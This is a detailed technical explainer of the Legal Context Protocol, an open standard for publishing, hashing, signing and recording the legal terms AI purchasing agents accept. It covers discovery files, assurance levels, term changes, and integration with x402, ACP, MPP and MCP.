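# The Legal Context Protocol: recording the terms an AI agent accepts before it buys

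## What the protocol does and where it came from

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is an open standard for purchases made by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to act on someone's behalf. A seller that adopts it publishes its legal terms where any agent can find them. If the seller also uses some optional features, both sides can later prove which version of the terms governed a sale. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit that has administered private dispute resolution since 1926, launched the standard on June 24, 2026, with Integra Ledger, a company that builds blockchain tools for legal documents.

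Booking a vacation shows why someone would want the protocol. In PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a trade-press report of September 23, a consumer tells an agent to book a trip for under $3,000. The agent still has to pick a fare, a hotel and perhaps a rental car, each with its own conditions. The fare might be non-refundable, or the hotel's terms might send every complaint to an arbitrator in another state. The consumer approved the budget but not these conditions, at least not in any way a record would show. Yet retailers such as Target, according to PYMNTS, already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

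### What a payment record leaves out

When people do business with each other, they usually leave evidence such as emails, drafts and a signed contract, and someone can say afterwards what both sides understood. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, a launch-day article from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), bases its case for the protocol on this observation. Agents that make millions of purchases a day may leave a partial record, two records that disagree, or no record. A payment system shows how much money moved and an identity system shows who acted, but neither records the terms of the deal, the law that governs it or the route to a remedy. The concern is largely about future volume. The AAA cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will be involved in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth more than $15 trillion.

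Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm that may hold investments in projects it covers, gives the example of a company whose AI purchasing agent buys a dataset from a supplier in India. The deal closes in seconds with no human review. A few days later, the company finds that half the files are corrupt and wants its money back. It has proof that it paid, but it does not know which terms applied, whether the supplier has changed them since, whether Indian or Korean law governs the sale, or where to complain.

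Many standards for agent commerce already existed when the project began. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* (2026) counts more than twenty as of March 2026 and groups them by function. Payment protocols such as x402 let an agent pay for a service. Commerce protocols such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) handle carts and checkout. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant know which agent it is dealing with, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can carry a signed record of what the user authorized the agent to buy. According to the project, none of the standards identifies the seller's terms by a fingerprint or ties those terms to the payment.

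The people who made that comparison want to fill the gap themselves, and their table marks LCP "yes" in ten of its thirteen rows. They also give UCP partial credit for recording acceptance of terms, and Four Pillars points out that both UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe already have a field for the web address of the terms. The gap is therefore somewhat narrower than "no legal layer at all". An agent can sometimes find a link to the terms, but it has no way to fix the version behind the link and attach that version to the payment.

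### Agents, fingerprints and consent

The principal is the person or organization for whom the agent acts. An agent has no legal existence of its own, so when it validly agrees to something within the authority the principal gave it, the principal has agreed to it.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same file gets the same result, and changing a single comma produces a different hash. People can use a hash to check whether a document has changed, but they can't rebuild a lost document from it.

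A digital signature is a code that someone produces with a secret key and that others can check with a matching public key. It shows that whoever held the secret key signed that exact content, but identifying the holder is a separate, large problem.

Online buyers can accept standard terms by clicking a button or ticking a box (clickwrap), or by going ahead with a purchase when the terms are posted somewhere on the site (browsewrap). In LCP's simplest form, an agent finds the terms and proceeds. Four Pillars compares this to clickwrap, but the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, part of the v1.4 draft, classes it as browsewrap, which fits better because nobody clicks anything. The appendix also notes that no binding authority settles whether an agent's purchase on those terms commits its principal. Part of the difficulty, according to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, is that contract doctrine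 developed around recognizable human acts such as browsing, clicking and checking out, while an agent spreads those acts across time and several layers of decision.

### The first draft

The two organizations had worked together before the protocol. David Fisher, Integra Ledger's chief executive, had worked with the AAA on its online elections. In September 2025 they announced a joint service for registering and authenticating documents on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Integra Ledger Launch Blockchain Document Authentication* (2025) cites the rise of AI-generated forgeries as the reason.

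Bridget McCormack, then chief executive of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), came to the protocol by thinking about disputes. In the AAA's podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* of May 26, 2026, she recalls asking what arbitrators would need to know once agents' deals started to go wrong, including whether they would need new expertise or training on new kinds of evidence. A conference panel on governance turned up the more basic problem that nobody had worked out how legal terms attach to a deal between two pieces of software. The click-through pages and terms of service that online commerce relies on assume a person at the screen.

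The first draft dates from March 2026, according to the changelog in Agent Legal Context's *Community* (2026). The project was then called Agent Legal Context, and its design relied much more on blockchain. On the Agent Legal Context home page, the seller's file has three fields: a version number, a hash of the terms, and the address of an online service that other software can query, which in the example is Integra Ledger's. In Agent Legal Context's *Specification Overview*, the seller first creates a blockchain record. The agent then includes the hash in its payment, and the document is checked against the hash after the transaction.

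### Trust in depth

Fisher and McCormack (2026) set out the reasoning behind the project in a white paper dated April 2026, *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*. They argue that showing identification, waiting for verification and clicking through terms were tiresome, but made cheating hard enough to keep most bad actors out. Agents remove that barrier, because software can invent identities in bulk and accept terms that nobody means to honor. Fisher and McCormack cite researchers at ETH Zurich whose AI models solved Google's reCAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines, every time.

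Their answer, "trust in depth", borrows from "defense in depth" in computer security, which means stacking several imperfect protections instead of trusting one. It has four layers. The bottom layer, human identity, requires an identifiable person behind every agent, however long the chain between them. Entity attestation connects that person to the company or other body they act for. Agreement integrity fixes what the parties agreed, and under which law, in a record that neither of them controls. Agent authorization establishes whose authority the agent has and the limits of that authority. How much proof each layer needs depends on the stakes, so a two-dollar call to a web service needs less than a five-million-euro contract.

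LCP mainly serves the agreement layer. Fisher and McCormack object that agent commerce treats the transaction as the whole agreement, even though a sale creates obligations that outlast the payment, such as warranties, performance standards and liability for breach. A payment record captures none of these. Even when two agents do negotiate such terms, each may keep its own version, with no way to establish which one counts. Contract law also assumes that a human weighed the terms and decided. An agent may well have applied rules that a human set, but somebody has to be able to show that afterwards.

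The paper also explains why a blockchain company would send people back to the courts. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in 1994, wanted software to extend contract law and included arbitrators in the design. The blockchains that came later could only run code that produces the same result on every machine. That code can reliably execute "if X then Y", but it cannot decide whether someone acted reasonably or in good faith, and much of contract law depends on those judgments.

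Fisher and McCormack's claim that a bad actor would have to compromise all four layers at once seems too strong. An attacker who takes over a properly authorized agent only has to break into that agent, which already has a real person, a real company and a valid authorization behind it. An agent can also accept a terrible clause by mistake, without any attack. The four layers should still make it harder to fake things on a large scale, which is the paper's main concern, but they give the vacation buyer little protection against a bad choice.

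A second paper followed, by McCormack and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, the paper examines what happens when an agent's deal goes wrong and nobody can explain what the agent agreed to or who authorized it.

### From the May draft to the launch

By May 2026 the project had its present name and a much simpler design. The v1.4 draft, in the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, requires a seller to publish only one field, the web address of its terms. Hashes, signatures and blockchain records became optional, and the drafters sorted the options into four levels of assurance. Four Pillars interprets the change as a judgment that complexity, more than missing technology, would keep sellers away.

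That is probably right, but the change gave up a permanent record of the agreement outside both parties' control. In April, Fisher and McCormack had written that only blockchain could provide one. In the version they launched, the buyer and seller each keep their own copy of the terms and use the hash to show that a copy is genuine, which works as long as somebody still has the file.

LCP launched on June 24. According to the announcement, which Cejvan (2026) reposted for the identity company Trinsic in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, the founding contributors included Google and IBM, and the specification and sample code were available that day. PYMNTS called LCP "a new open standard" three months later, when the standard's first draft was about six months old.

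The preview site of the Legal Context Protocol describes Integra Ledger as the protocol's creator and primary technology steward, responsible for the reference implementation, the working code that other developers can copy. The AAA, the other steward, makes sure the standard meets the needs of real adjudication and enforcement. McCormack calls the AAA "just a convener" and argues that an organization with no commercial stake in the volume of transactions makes a credible neutral. That is reasonable, but the AAA's business is administering disputes, and Integra Ledger supplies software that connects the protocol to payment systems, so both have services to offer around the standard, which is itself free. The two organizations plan to hand the standard to a neutral foundation, and McCormack has named the Linux Foundation as the goal.

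The stewards are fairly careful to state the protocol's limits. LCP does not write anyone's terms or advise on them, so a seller can use it to publish harsh terms as easily as generous ones. It does not require a blockchain. The AAA says LCP provides proof of what the parties agreed to but does not make their agreement enforceable; a court or arbitrator still has to decide whether the agreement binds anyone. The AAA also denies that the protocol slows or blocks deals, although PYMNTS reports that it halts some purchases until a person signs off.

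McCormack also says on the podcast that LCP does nothing about an agent that invents a fact or believes it has authority it lacks. For the vacation buyer, the protocol could show exactly which cancellation policy the agent accepted, but not whether accepting it was sensible.

### A purchase in five steps

The steps below follow the AAA's launch-day account and Four Pillars' reading of the launched specification. They assume a seller that publishes a hash.

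1. The seller saves its terms as a standalone file. It then posts a second, very small file that points to the terms, at an address that follows the same pattern on every website.
2. The agent looks up that address, reads the terms and compares them with any rules its principal has set.
3. Just before payment, the seller sends the hash of the terms that apply to this particular sale. The agent downloads the terms, calculates the hash for itself, and stops if the two do not match.
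4. The agent accepts, either simply by paying or by adding a digital signature first. The hash goes into the record of the payment.
5. Buyer and seller each keep a copy of the terms. If they fall out later, either one can recalculate the hash from its copy and compare it with the hash in the payment record.

If the seller publishes no hash, the agent can still read the terms and save a copy before it pays, but it has no hash to check that copy against. If the seller later produces a different text, the buyer is back to arguing about which file is real.

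## Publishing terms that an agent can find

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) project points out in *The Problem* that a website's terms could be almost anywhere today: at /terms or /tos, in a PDF three clicks deep, behind a footer link to another domain, or nowhere at all. An agent that has never visited the site has to guess. Under LCP, sellers put a file at the same path on every domain, /.well-known/legal-context.json, before any agent arrives. The ".well-known" folder is an existing web convention for small files that software expects to find at a fixed path.

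Suppose a company sells weather data at weather.example. The smallest discovery file it can publish has one field:

```json
{
  "terms": "https://weather.example/legal/terms-v3.md"
}
```

Four Pillars found that the launched schema still requires only the `terms` field, as the May 2026 draft (v1.4) did. Software can use the schema to check a file's structure. The field's value must be a full address beginning with https://, and the server must deliver both the discovery file and the terms over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. An HTTPS site holds a certificate for its domain name, so the agent knows that the file came from weather.example, but not who runs the site.

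The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* estimates that the whole process of publishing terms takes five minutes. That is about right for creating the discovery file, but a company whose terms exist only as a web page will need longer to produce the document the file points to.

### Why a section of a web page won't do

The terms must be a standalone file that anyone can download with one ordinary request, not a dynamically generated page or a section of a longer page. A web page usually also contains menus, cookie notices and scripts, and some of the text may appear only after a click. Two visitors can also receive different pages from the same address. With such a page, neither side in a later dispute has a single fixed document to present as the terms.

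The May draft accepts any format, including PDF and Word. According to Four Pillars, the specification released at launch recommends Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists), JSON or unformatted text, and advises against PDF and HTML, which describe how a page looks. Quicklizard's *The Legal Context Protocol* (2026), a blog post from a pricing-software company, reports the same recommendations.

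Vaughan points out, in a draft internet standard on machine readability, that a terms-of-service document pasted whole into a JSON file is no easier for software to interpret than the same words on a web page. Unless a seller breaks its terms into separate labeled values, such as a refund period in days, Markdown is probably the better choice, since an agent's language model can read prose anyway.

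### The optional fields

The weather company can add more to the discovery file. A full version might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "terms": "https://weather.example/legal/terms-v3.md",
  "termsFormat": "markdown",
  "atrHash": "0x5be2...91c4",
  "acceptanceRequired": true,
  "disputeResolution": {
    "method": "AAA Commercial Arbitration Rules",
    "jurisdiction": "Illinois, USA",
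    "contact": "claims@weather.example",
    "clauseId": "sha256:0x88d0...3fa7",
    "source": "https://arbitrator.example/clauses/standard",
    "catalog": "https://arbitrator.example/services.json"
  },
  "returns": "https://weather.example/refunds",
  "contact": {
    "legal": "legal@weather.example",
    "technical": "support@weather.example"
  },
  "api": "https://weather.example/legal-records"
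}
```

The meanings below come from the May draft, with some details from an earlier version of the Legal Context Protocol's *Schema*.

| Field | What the seller enters | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `termsFormat` | The format of the terms document | Decide before downloading whether it can read the document. Without this field, it relies on the format label that the server sends with the file. |
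| `atrHash` | The SHA-256 hash of the terms document, written as "0x" and 64 characters | Check that its copy is the version the seller published |
| `acceptanceRequired` | `true` if the buyer must accept explicitly, with a signature, before buying; the default is `false` | Know in advance that it needs a signature |
| `disputeResolution` | The rules for disputes (`method`), the governing jurisdiction, a contact for filing, the hash of the dispute clause (`clauseId`), the address of its text (`source`) and the provider's list of services (`catalog`) | Compare the dispute arrangements with its principal's rules, and confirm the wording of the clause |
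| `returns` | The address of a returns or claims service | Start a return without searching the site |
| `contact` | Legal and technical contacts | Pass a problem to a person at the seller |
| `api` | The address of an online service for legal records | Look up an agreement, verify a document or file a dispute, if the service offers these |

Anyone on the internet can read this file, so confidential prices and personal phone numbers don't belong in it. The Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* also recommends limiting how often a visitor can request it.

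Agents are supposed to ignore fields they don't recognize, which lets the standard grow without breaking older software. But if the weather company misspells the hash field's name as `atrhash`, an agent may skip the field without reporting an error and treat the terms as if they had no hash.

### Choosing a level

The four levels of assurance correspond to the fields a seller fills in. In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a seller of online data services moves up through all four levels as its sales to one corporate customer grow, and the weather company could do much the same.

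Level 1 (Informational) is usually enough for a one-cent data call. The file holds only `terms`, and the agent accepts them by paying. The buyer in the appendix allows Level 1 for single calls up to $10. This level costs almost nothing, but it provides no hash to settle a later dispute over which text is real.

Level 2 (Provable) adds `atrHash` and suits a monthly plan, where the terms may well change between charges. The appendix's buyer uses it for subscriptions of up to $5,000 a month. Adding the hash to the discovery file takes a minute. Most of the work is in the checkout software, which should also send the hash in the proposal (the seller's message just before payment) and repeat it on the receipt. The Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation* notes that one hash covers every sale made under the same document, possibly millions. A seller with stable terms can therefore use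 Level 2 for its one-cent calls too, at almost no extra cost per sale. I see little reason for such a seller to stop at Level 1 once its checkout can send the hash.

Under *Content Storage*, The Legal Context Protocol suggests special storage for hashed terms, such as IPFS, a file-sharing network that derives each file's address from its content. IPFS is cheap, but somebody has to keep hosting the file. Arweave, a similar network, costs more but keeps the file permanently. Most sellers need neither, because the terms only have to be downloadable at the moment of purchase, and an ordinary web server can do that.

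Level 3 (Signed) suits an annual contract better. The seller sets `acceptanceRequired` to `true`, and the buyer's side signs before the deal closes. In the appendix, this happens at a commitment of $25,000, which the buyer's rules also require a person to approve. The seller needs software to check and store signatures, and it will lose customers whose agents can't sign. Level 3 accepts any digital signature standard, but the discovery file has no field for naming the ones a seller can handle, so the buyer and seller have to agree on a standard some other way.

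Level 4 (Integrated) adds dispute, returns and contact details, and can link to services such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money until delivery. It suits cross-border procurement, where the buyer wants to know before signing who would hear a complaint and where. The seller has to choose a dispute provider, agree on a clause with its lawyers and keep the linked services running. This is usually a waste for cheap, frequent sales, because a formal dispute costs far more than the purchase. The Legal Context Protocol suggests that such sellers have a trusted intermediary compare what was promised with what arrived, before or around the time the payment settles.

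Four Pillars interprets the launched specification as letting a seller adopt any level without the ones below it. That works for some fields, and the weather company could list a returns address in a file with no hash. It does not really work for Level 3, because the buyer signs the hash. The file also has no field for its level, so an agent has to infer the level from the fields it finds. Two agents could disagree about a file that names an arbitrator but has no hash. Sellers can avoid this problem by adopting the levels in order.

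Each domain has one discovery file, with one terms address and one `acceptanceRequired` setting, which apply to every kind of sale on that domain. If the weather company requires signatures for its annual contracts, it also requires them for its one-cent calls. To avoid this, it could put the contracts on a separate subdomain, such as contracts.weather.example, with its own discovery file.

### Changing the terms

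Once a seller publishes a hash, the server must deliver exactly the same terms document, byte for byte, every time. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 2* rules out inserted content and versions that vary by visitor. Exporting the same PDF again often writes a new creation date into the file, and some editors change the invisible characters at the ends of lines. Either change breaks the rule and produces a new hash, even if the wording stays the same.

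Deliberate changes to the terms need care because an agent may cache the discovery file, keeping a local copy to avoid downloading it again. The agent may reuse this copy for up to 24 hours and must then fetch a fresh one. If the weather company changes its terms at noon, an agent that downloaded the file at 11 a.m. may rely on the old version until 11 a.m. the next day.

If the company overwrites the old terms at the same address, that agent downloads the new text, compares it with the old hash and finds a mismatch. It is safer to give each version its own address, such as terms-v3.md and terms-v4.md, and to leave the old one in place for at least a day. The company should then send the new address and the new hash in every proposal, or honor the old terms until that day has passed. It can also use the web server's standard caching settings to ask agents to refresh sooner.

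If each version of the terms has its own address and there is no hash, an agent with a day-old discovery file will read version 3 and buy, while the seller assumes that version 4 applies, and neither will notice. A Level 1 seller may therefore prefer to overwrite the file in place and archive each old version privately.

Under the protocol, new terms do not apply to earlier purchases, because the hash on each receipt identifies the version that applies to that sale. A company with monthly plans should state in its terms whether each renewal falls under the version in force on the renewal date.

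### Mistakes and how they look to an agent

Generating terms for each session causes problems once a seller publishes a hash. If the server writes the customer's name or the current date into the document, every download has a different hash. The agent finds a mismatch just before payment and halts, because it can't tell from the hash whether the change is a personal greeting or a rewritten liability clause.

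Sellers that do need custom terms can follow the Legal Context Protocol's *Private and Custom Terms*. The server creates a document for one buyer, calculates its hash and sends the hash in the proposal with a temporary link. For that sale, the link replaces the address in the discovery file. The agent downloads, checks and saves the document, and the link expires within minutes. The link should contain a long random string so that nobody else can guess it.

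A hash left over from an old version produces the same mismatch. Someone may edit a clause and forget to update `atrHash`, or copy one of the project's sample files without replacing its hash (most of the samples use the hash of the phrase "Hello World!"). The fault can be hard to trace. Quicklizard describes an agent that checks the terms against the discovery file, Four Pillars describes one that checks them against the proposal, and the agent in the appendix does both. A seller with an old hash in one place and the right hash in the other would therefore lose only some customers. Because a halted purchase may look to the seller like no purchase at all, a daily test that downloads the terms and recalculates the hash is worthwhile.

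A sale can fail even if a PDF's hash matches, because the buyer's agent may be unable to read the file. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* gives the example of a buyer whose software reads only JSON and who may reject a seller that offers only PDF. A scanned contract is worse because it is an image, so an agent without text recognition can verify the file but can't read the terms.

The most awkward mistake is to let the terms file fall out of step with the website, because the agent gets no warning. Suppose the weather company's lawyers shorten the refund period on its website from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates terms-v3.md. The file's hash still matches, so the agent buys with a 30-day refund period on record. LCP doesn't compare the agent's terms with the ones that human visitors see. Quicklizard expects agents to notice when a seller's pricing conflicts with its published terms,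 and to shop elsewhere, but an agent can notice a conflict between two texts only if it has read both. The simplest remedy is to generate the web page and the downloadable file from the same source text.

### Binding rules and changes between drafts

The specification follows an internet convention in which MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a strong recommendation and MAY a free choice. The core text of the May draft requires the seller only to publish a valid JSON file at the fixed address, use HTTPS, and include a `terms` field that points to a standalone document. It also strongly recommends that the server label the document's format when sending it. The pages on the four levels, custom terms, storage and buyer policy are all marked as advisory.

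The byte-for-byte rule is a MUST, although it appears on an advisory page, so a seller that breaks it could argue that it still follows the standard. That argument would not help the seller much, because any agent that checks the hash will refuse to buy.

The requirements changed a great deal during the spring. The table compares the first draft with the May draft. Agent Legal Context's *Discovery* lists the first draft's fields. Agent Legal Context's *Acceptance Tiers* required an explicit acceptance to be signed using EIP-712, a signature format from the Ethereum blockchain.

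| | First draft, March 2026 (v1.0.0) | May 2026 draft (v1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | `version`, `contentHash`, `api` | `terms` |
| Address of the terms | Optional, with separate entries for people and machines | Required, with one entry |
| Name of the hash field | `contentHash` | `atrHash` |
| Explicit acceptance | EIP-712 signature, recorded through the `api` service | Any digital signature standard |
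| Main copy of the terms | The snapshot that the `api` service stores | The copies that buyer and seller keep |

The simpler design dropped two useful features of the first draft: an optional field for the date when the terms took effect, and separate addresses for the human and machine versions. Separate addresses would have let an agent compare the two versions and perhaps catch the refund mistake above.

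Agent Legal Context's *Schema* sets out a version between these drafts that required two fields, `version` and `terms`. A later revision dropped `version` but still called the hash `contentHash`. A seller that copied that revision has a valid discovery file today, because it includes `terms`. But an agent built for the newer name will ignore `contentHash` and treat the seller as Level 1, so a buyer that insists on Level 2 will decline even though the file contains the correct hash. A file that follows the first draft will fail the check, because it may have no `terms` field or may have a group of addresses where the launched schema expects a single address.

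## Checking and recording the terms at the moment of purchase

An agent may read a seller's discovery file hours before it buys anything, and the seller may change its terms in between. Agent Legal Context's *Transaction-Time Verification*, from one of the earlier drafts, therefore separates discovery from the transaction. At discovery time, the agent decides whether to deal with the seller. At transaction time, right before it pays, it downloads, checks and saves the terms. Four Pillars found the same procedure in the material released at launch, with the hash renamed `atrHash`.

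### Why the hash belongs in the proposal

When an agent buys a monthly plan from the weather company, it checks the terms against the hash in the proposal, saves them, pays, and keeps the receipt that repeats the hash. Most payment protocols for agents already have a natural place for the hash, because the seller makes a proposal before the buyer commits. The draft also allows a seller to put the hash only in the receipt, but treats this as weaker because the agent doesn't learn which terms applied until after it has paid.

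Suppose that at noon the company replaces version 3 of its terms, which allows refunds for 30 days, with version 4, which allows them for 14. An agent that read version 3 at 11 a.m. starts its purchase at 12:05. If the hash comes only in the receipt, the agent finds out after paying that it doesn't match the document it read. If the hash comes in the proposal, the outcome depends on which file the agent downloads. If it downloads version 3 from the old address, the hashes differ and it halts.

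If the agent downloads version 4 of the terms, the file matches the hash quoted in the proposal and the purchase goes ahead, even though the agent has only evaluated version 3. To catch the change, the agent should keep the hash of the text it evaluated and, if the proposal quotes a different one, evaluate the new text before paying. The draft's procedure doesn't include this comparison. In the Legal Context Protocol's worked example, the agent checks the hash at discovery and again when the proposal arrives. This has the same effect, provided the second check uses the copy the agent evaluated and not a fresh download.

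The American Arbitration Association describes the proof as a byproduct of payment that adds no step to the transaction. This is nearly true for the seller, but the buyer's agent has to download, hash and store a file. That takes very little time for a document of a few kilobytes. Reading the document takes longer, though a sensible agent would read it even if no proof were needed.

### Working out a hash

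The phrase "Hello World!", the source of the hash in most of the project's sample files, makes a good short example. A computer stores that phrase as twelve bytes, here in hexadecimal, a way of writing numbers with sixteen digits (0 to 9 and a to f):

```
48 65 6c 6c 6f 20 57 6f 72 6c 64 21
```

The last byte, 21, is the exclamation mark. SHA-256 first pads the message to a block of 64 bytes by adding a marker, a run of zeros and the length of the message (96 bits). It then scrambles the block in 64 rounds of additions, shifts and other simple operations. The result always has 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, however long the document is. These are the results with and without the exclamation mark:

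```
Hello World!
7f83b1657ff1fc53b92dc18148a1d65dfc2d4b1fa3d677284addd200126d9069

Hello World
a591a6d40bf420404a011733cfb7b190d62c65bf0bcda32b57b277d9ad9f146e
```

The first value is the one in the samples, without the "0x" prefix. The two values match in only five of the 64 positions, and about four would match by chance, so the agent can't judge the size of a change from a mismatch.

On most Linux computers, anyone can repeat the calculation with this command:

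```
printf '%s' 'Hello World!' | sha256sum
```

The more familiar `echo` command is a common cause of puzzling mismatches because it adds an invisible line break at the end, which produces a third value.

A dishonest seller might try to write two contracts with the same hash, show the agent the generous one and produce the harsh one later. Because the seller controls both texts, it can use any matching pair, which is easier to find than a match for a document someone else has written. With SHA-256, a brute-force search would still take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make. The Legal Context Protocol project's first draft named the difficulty of finding such a pair as the basis of its document security, and required a move to another hash function if SHA-256 ever failed.

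### Signing the acceptance

The hash identifies the document but not the buyer who accepted it, which is why Level 3 adds a signature. In the Legal Context Protocol's worked example, the signature covers the hash, the parameters of the agreement and the time. For an annual contract with the weather company, the signed record might look like this:

```json
{
  "seller": "weather.example",
  "buyer": "acme.example",
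  "order": "2026-1187",
  "commitment": "25000 USD per year",
  "atrHash": "0x5be2...91c4",
  "signedAt": "2026-12-01T12:05:00Z",
  "key": "agent-key-2026-A",
  "signature": "0x93d0...b7e2"
}
```

The field names are only illustrative, because the May draft leaves the format to the parties. The Legal Context Protocol recommends that software reject a signature if its hash doesn't match the version of the terms on offer. This prevents someone from reusing an old signature after the terms change, but not from attaching it to a second order under the same terms. Including a unique order number in the signed content prevents this by tying the signature to one sale.

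In the worked example, the agent signs with its own key, `agent-key-2026-A`, after a person has approved the deal. The Legal Context Protocol's description of Level 3 also lets the person sign directly. This is better evidence of approval, because the agent's signature looks the same whether or not anybody approved the deal. If the agent signs, proof of the approval exists only in the buyer's own files.

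An agent could also show a person a summary and then sign the hash of a longer document that the person never saw, and the signature would still be valid. The Legal Context Protocol therefore requires the displayed document to be byte-for-byte identical to the one whose hash is signed. Software can enforce this by calculating the hash from the displayed file. The agent can still show a summary to help the reader, as long as it also shows the full document.

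The project is too confident in places about Level 3. It claims that the signer of a verified document cannot repudiate the signature, because "the signer either produced the signature or they did not." But in its security advice, the project warns that anyone who steals an agent's key can make commitments in the principal's name. It recommends keeping keys in special hardware, using short-lived keys with a narrow scope, or splitting the power to sign between several devices. If a key is stolen, the principal should cancel it immediately and warn every business with which it has an open agreement.

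### Private terms

The temporary links for custom terms need no passwords or encryption, because each document stays online only long enough for the agent to download it. A seller whose terms are all private still publishes a discovery file, but under the May draft the `terms` address may lead to a short notice that the real terms will come with the proposal, as the Legal Context Protocol explains under Level 4. The agent can then read the real terms only between receiving the proposal and paying. If a person must approve the deal, that person should read the agent's saved copy, since the link may well have expired.

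A matching hash gives the agent less assurance than usual when the link is temporary, because the hash and the document arrive from the same seller at the same moment. The match mainly confirms that the download is complete. The hash becomes useful later, if one of the parties needs to show which custom document went with the sale.

Saving a copy of the terms matters more when they are private. Integra Ledger's software, which the Legal Context Protocol describes as one possible implementation, copies public terms to the file-sharing network IPFS the first time it encounters their hash. If the seller's website disappears and the agent loses its file, anyone can still fetch the IPFS copy. The software deliberately doesn't copy private terms. Once the temporary link to them expires, a buyer that loses its copy has to ask the seller for another, possibly during a dispute between the two.

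Some companies will want to store private terms for years in encrypted form. The Legal Context Protocol recommends hashing the readable text before encrypting it. If the weather company encrypts one contract for two recipients, it gets two different files, but both decrypt to the same text with the same hash. The company can also change its encryption keys without affecting the hash on old receipts.

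A hash doesn't always keep a private document secret. A competitor that has the company's standard contract and lacks only the price can hash a version with each plausible price and look for a match with the real contract's hash. Normally only the buyer and seller see that hash, but anyone can see it if it is on a public blockchain. The project's privacy advice covers only the milder problem that using the same hash on several public payments reveals that they share the same terms. A line of random characters in each private contract would prevent both problems.

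### How the hash travels

LCP has no payment channel, so other protocols have to carry the hash. The Legal Context Protocol's *Naming Conventions* provide a format for each kind of field these protocols use. A text field gets a label such as `lcp:sha256:0x7f83b165...`, structured data gets an entry named `legalContext`, and a fixed-length byte field gets the hash alone.

x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare founded, takes its name from a standard web response, "402 Payment Required". When an agent asks the weather company for data, the server replies with this response and a price. In the Legal Context Protocol's *x402 Integration*, a page from the spring drafts, the seller adds the hash to a field that version 2 of x402 reserves for extensions:

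```json
{
  "extensions": {
    "legalContext": {
      "type": "sha256",
      "value": "0x7f83b165..."
    }
  }
}
```

After payment, the settlement response repeats the hash. A seller can also put the hash in a separate header (a labeled line sent with the response) named `X-LCP-Hash`. The header works with any version of x402, but it isn't part of that protocol, so an agent that doesn't know about LCP will probably ignore it. In version 2, an agent can make many payments in one session. The hash set at the start applies to all of them, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the check for every one-cent call.

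In the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the seller creates a checkout session before the buyer completes the purchase, and the session includes a list of links to documents such as the terms of use and the return policy. The Legal Context Protocol's *ACP Integration* adds a link to the discovery file to this list and puts the hash in a separate `legalContext` entry next to it. The link alone provides only Level 1. A seller can send both today because ACP accepts extra entries, but in the May draft the hash entry was not yet a registered ACP extension. Two sellers might therefore put it in different places, and an agent has no particular reason to look for it.

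The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to outside tools and isn't a payment protocol. The Legal Context Protocol's *MCP* guidance suggests that a seller with a purchasing tool add a sentence to the tool's description asking the caller to verify the legal terms first. Because the description is only text that the model reads, a model can skip the check and still make the purchase.

In the Legal Context Protocol's *MCP as Delivery Mechanism*, LCP becomes a set of tools that an agent can use with any payment protocol. The agent gives `verify_terms` an address and an expected hash, and gives `accept_terms` an agreement number, a hash and a signature. The suggested order of steps doesn't quite work, because the agent needs the agreement number to accept the terms, but another tool creates the record containing that number after the transaction.

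A bigger drawback is that an agent that uses `verify_terms` on someone else's server has to trust the answer, when it could do the same calculation itself in a line or two of code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes MCP's specification as falling short on security, which is another reason to keep this check on the buyer's own machine.

### Two files, two matching hashes

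According to the American Arbitration Association, recalculating the hash after a sale means that neither party has to trust the other's records. Whether this works depends on where the parties record the hash and who controls that record.

Suppose the weather company sends its hash in the `X-LCP-Hash` header but the payment doesn't include it. Three weeks later, the buyer wants a refund. The buyer produces version 3 of the terms, which allows refunds for 30 days, and says the proposal quoted that version's hash. The company produces version 4, which allows only 14 days, and says the hash was version 4's. Recalculating the hashes can't settle the dispute, because each file matches the hash its owner names and the parties disagree about which hash was in the message.

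The HTTPS connection won't settle it either. It let the agent verify at the time that the message came from weather.example, but both ends of the connection share the same session keys. The buyer could therefore have made up the message afterwards, and a recording of the session wouldn't rule that out.

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and Tempo Labs, adds to each proposal a code that the seller calculates with a secret key. The code lets the seller confirm that nobody altered its proposal. The Legal Context Protocol's *MPP Integration* describes the seller as cryptographically committed to the hash under that code. But the code gives the buyer little to show an outsider, because only someone with the key can check it, and anyone with the key can produce a valid code for a different hash.

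The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix B* acknowledges the problem with the header. The seller in such a setup keeps a private list of which payment went with which hash, so an outside auditor has to consult the seller's records. The buyer has its receipt, but if the seller didn't sign it, the seller can dispute that too.

A buyer's signed acceptance can settle the dispute for the company but not for the buyer. If the company has the buyer's signature on version 4's hash, the buyer has little left to argue unless someone stole its key. But the buyer's signature on version 3 doesn't prove its case, because the buyer could have backdated it. To hold the company to version 3, the buyer needs something the company signed.

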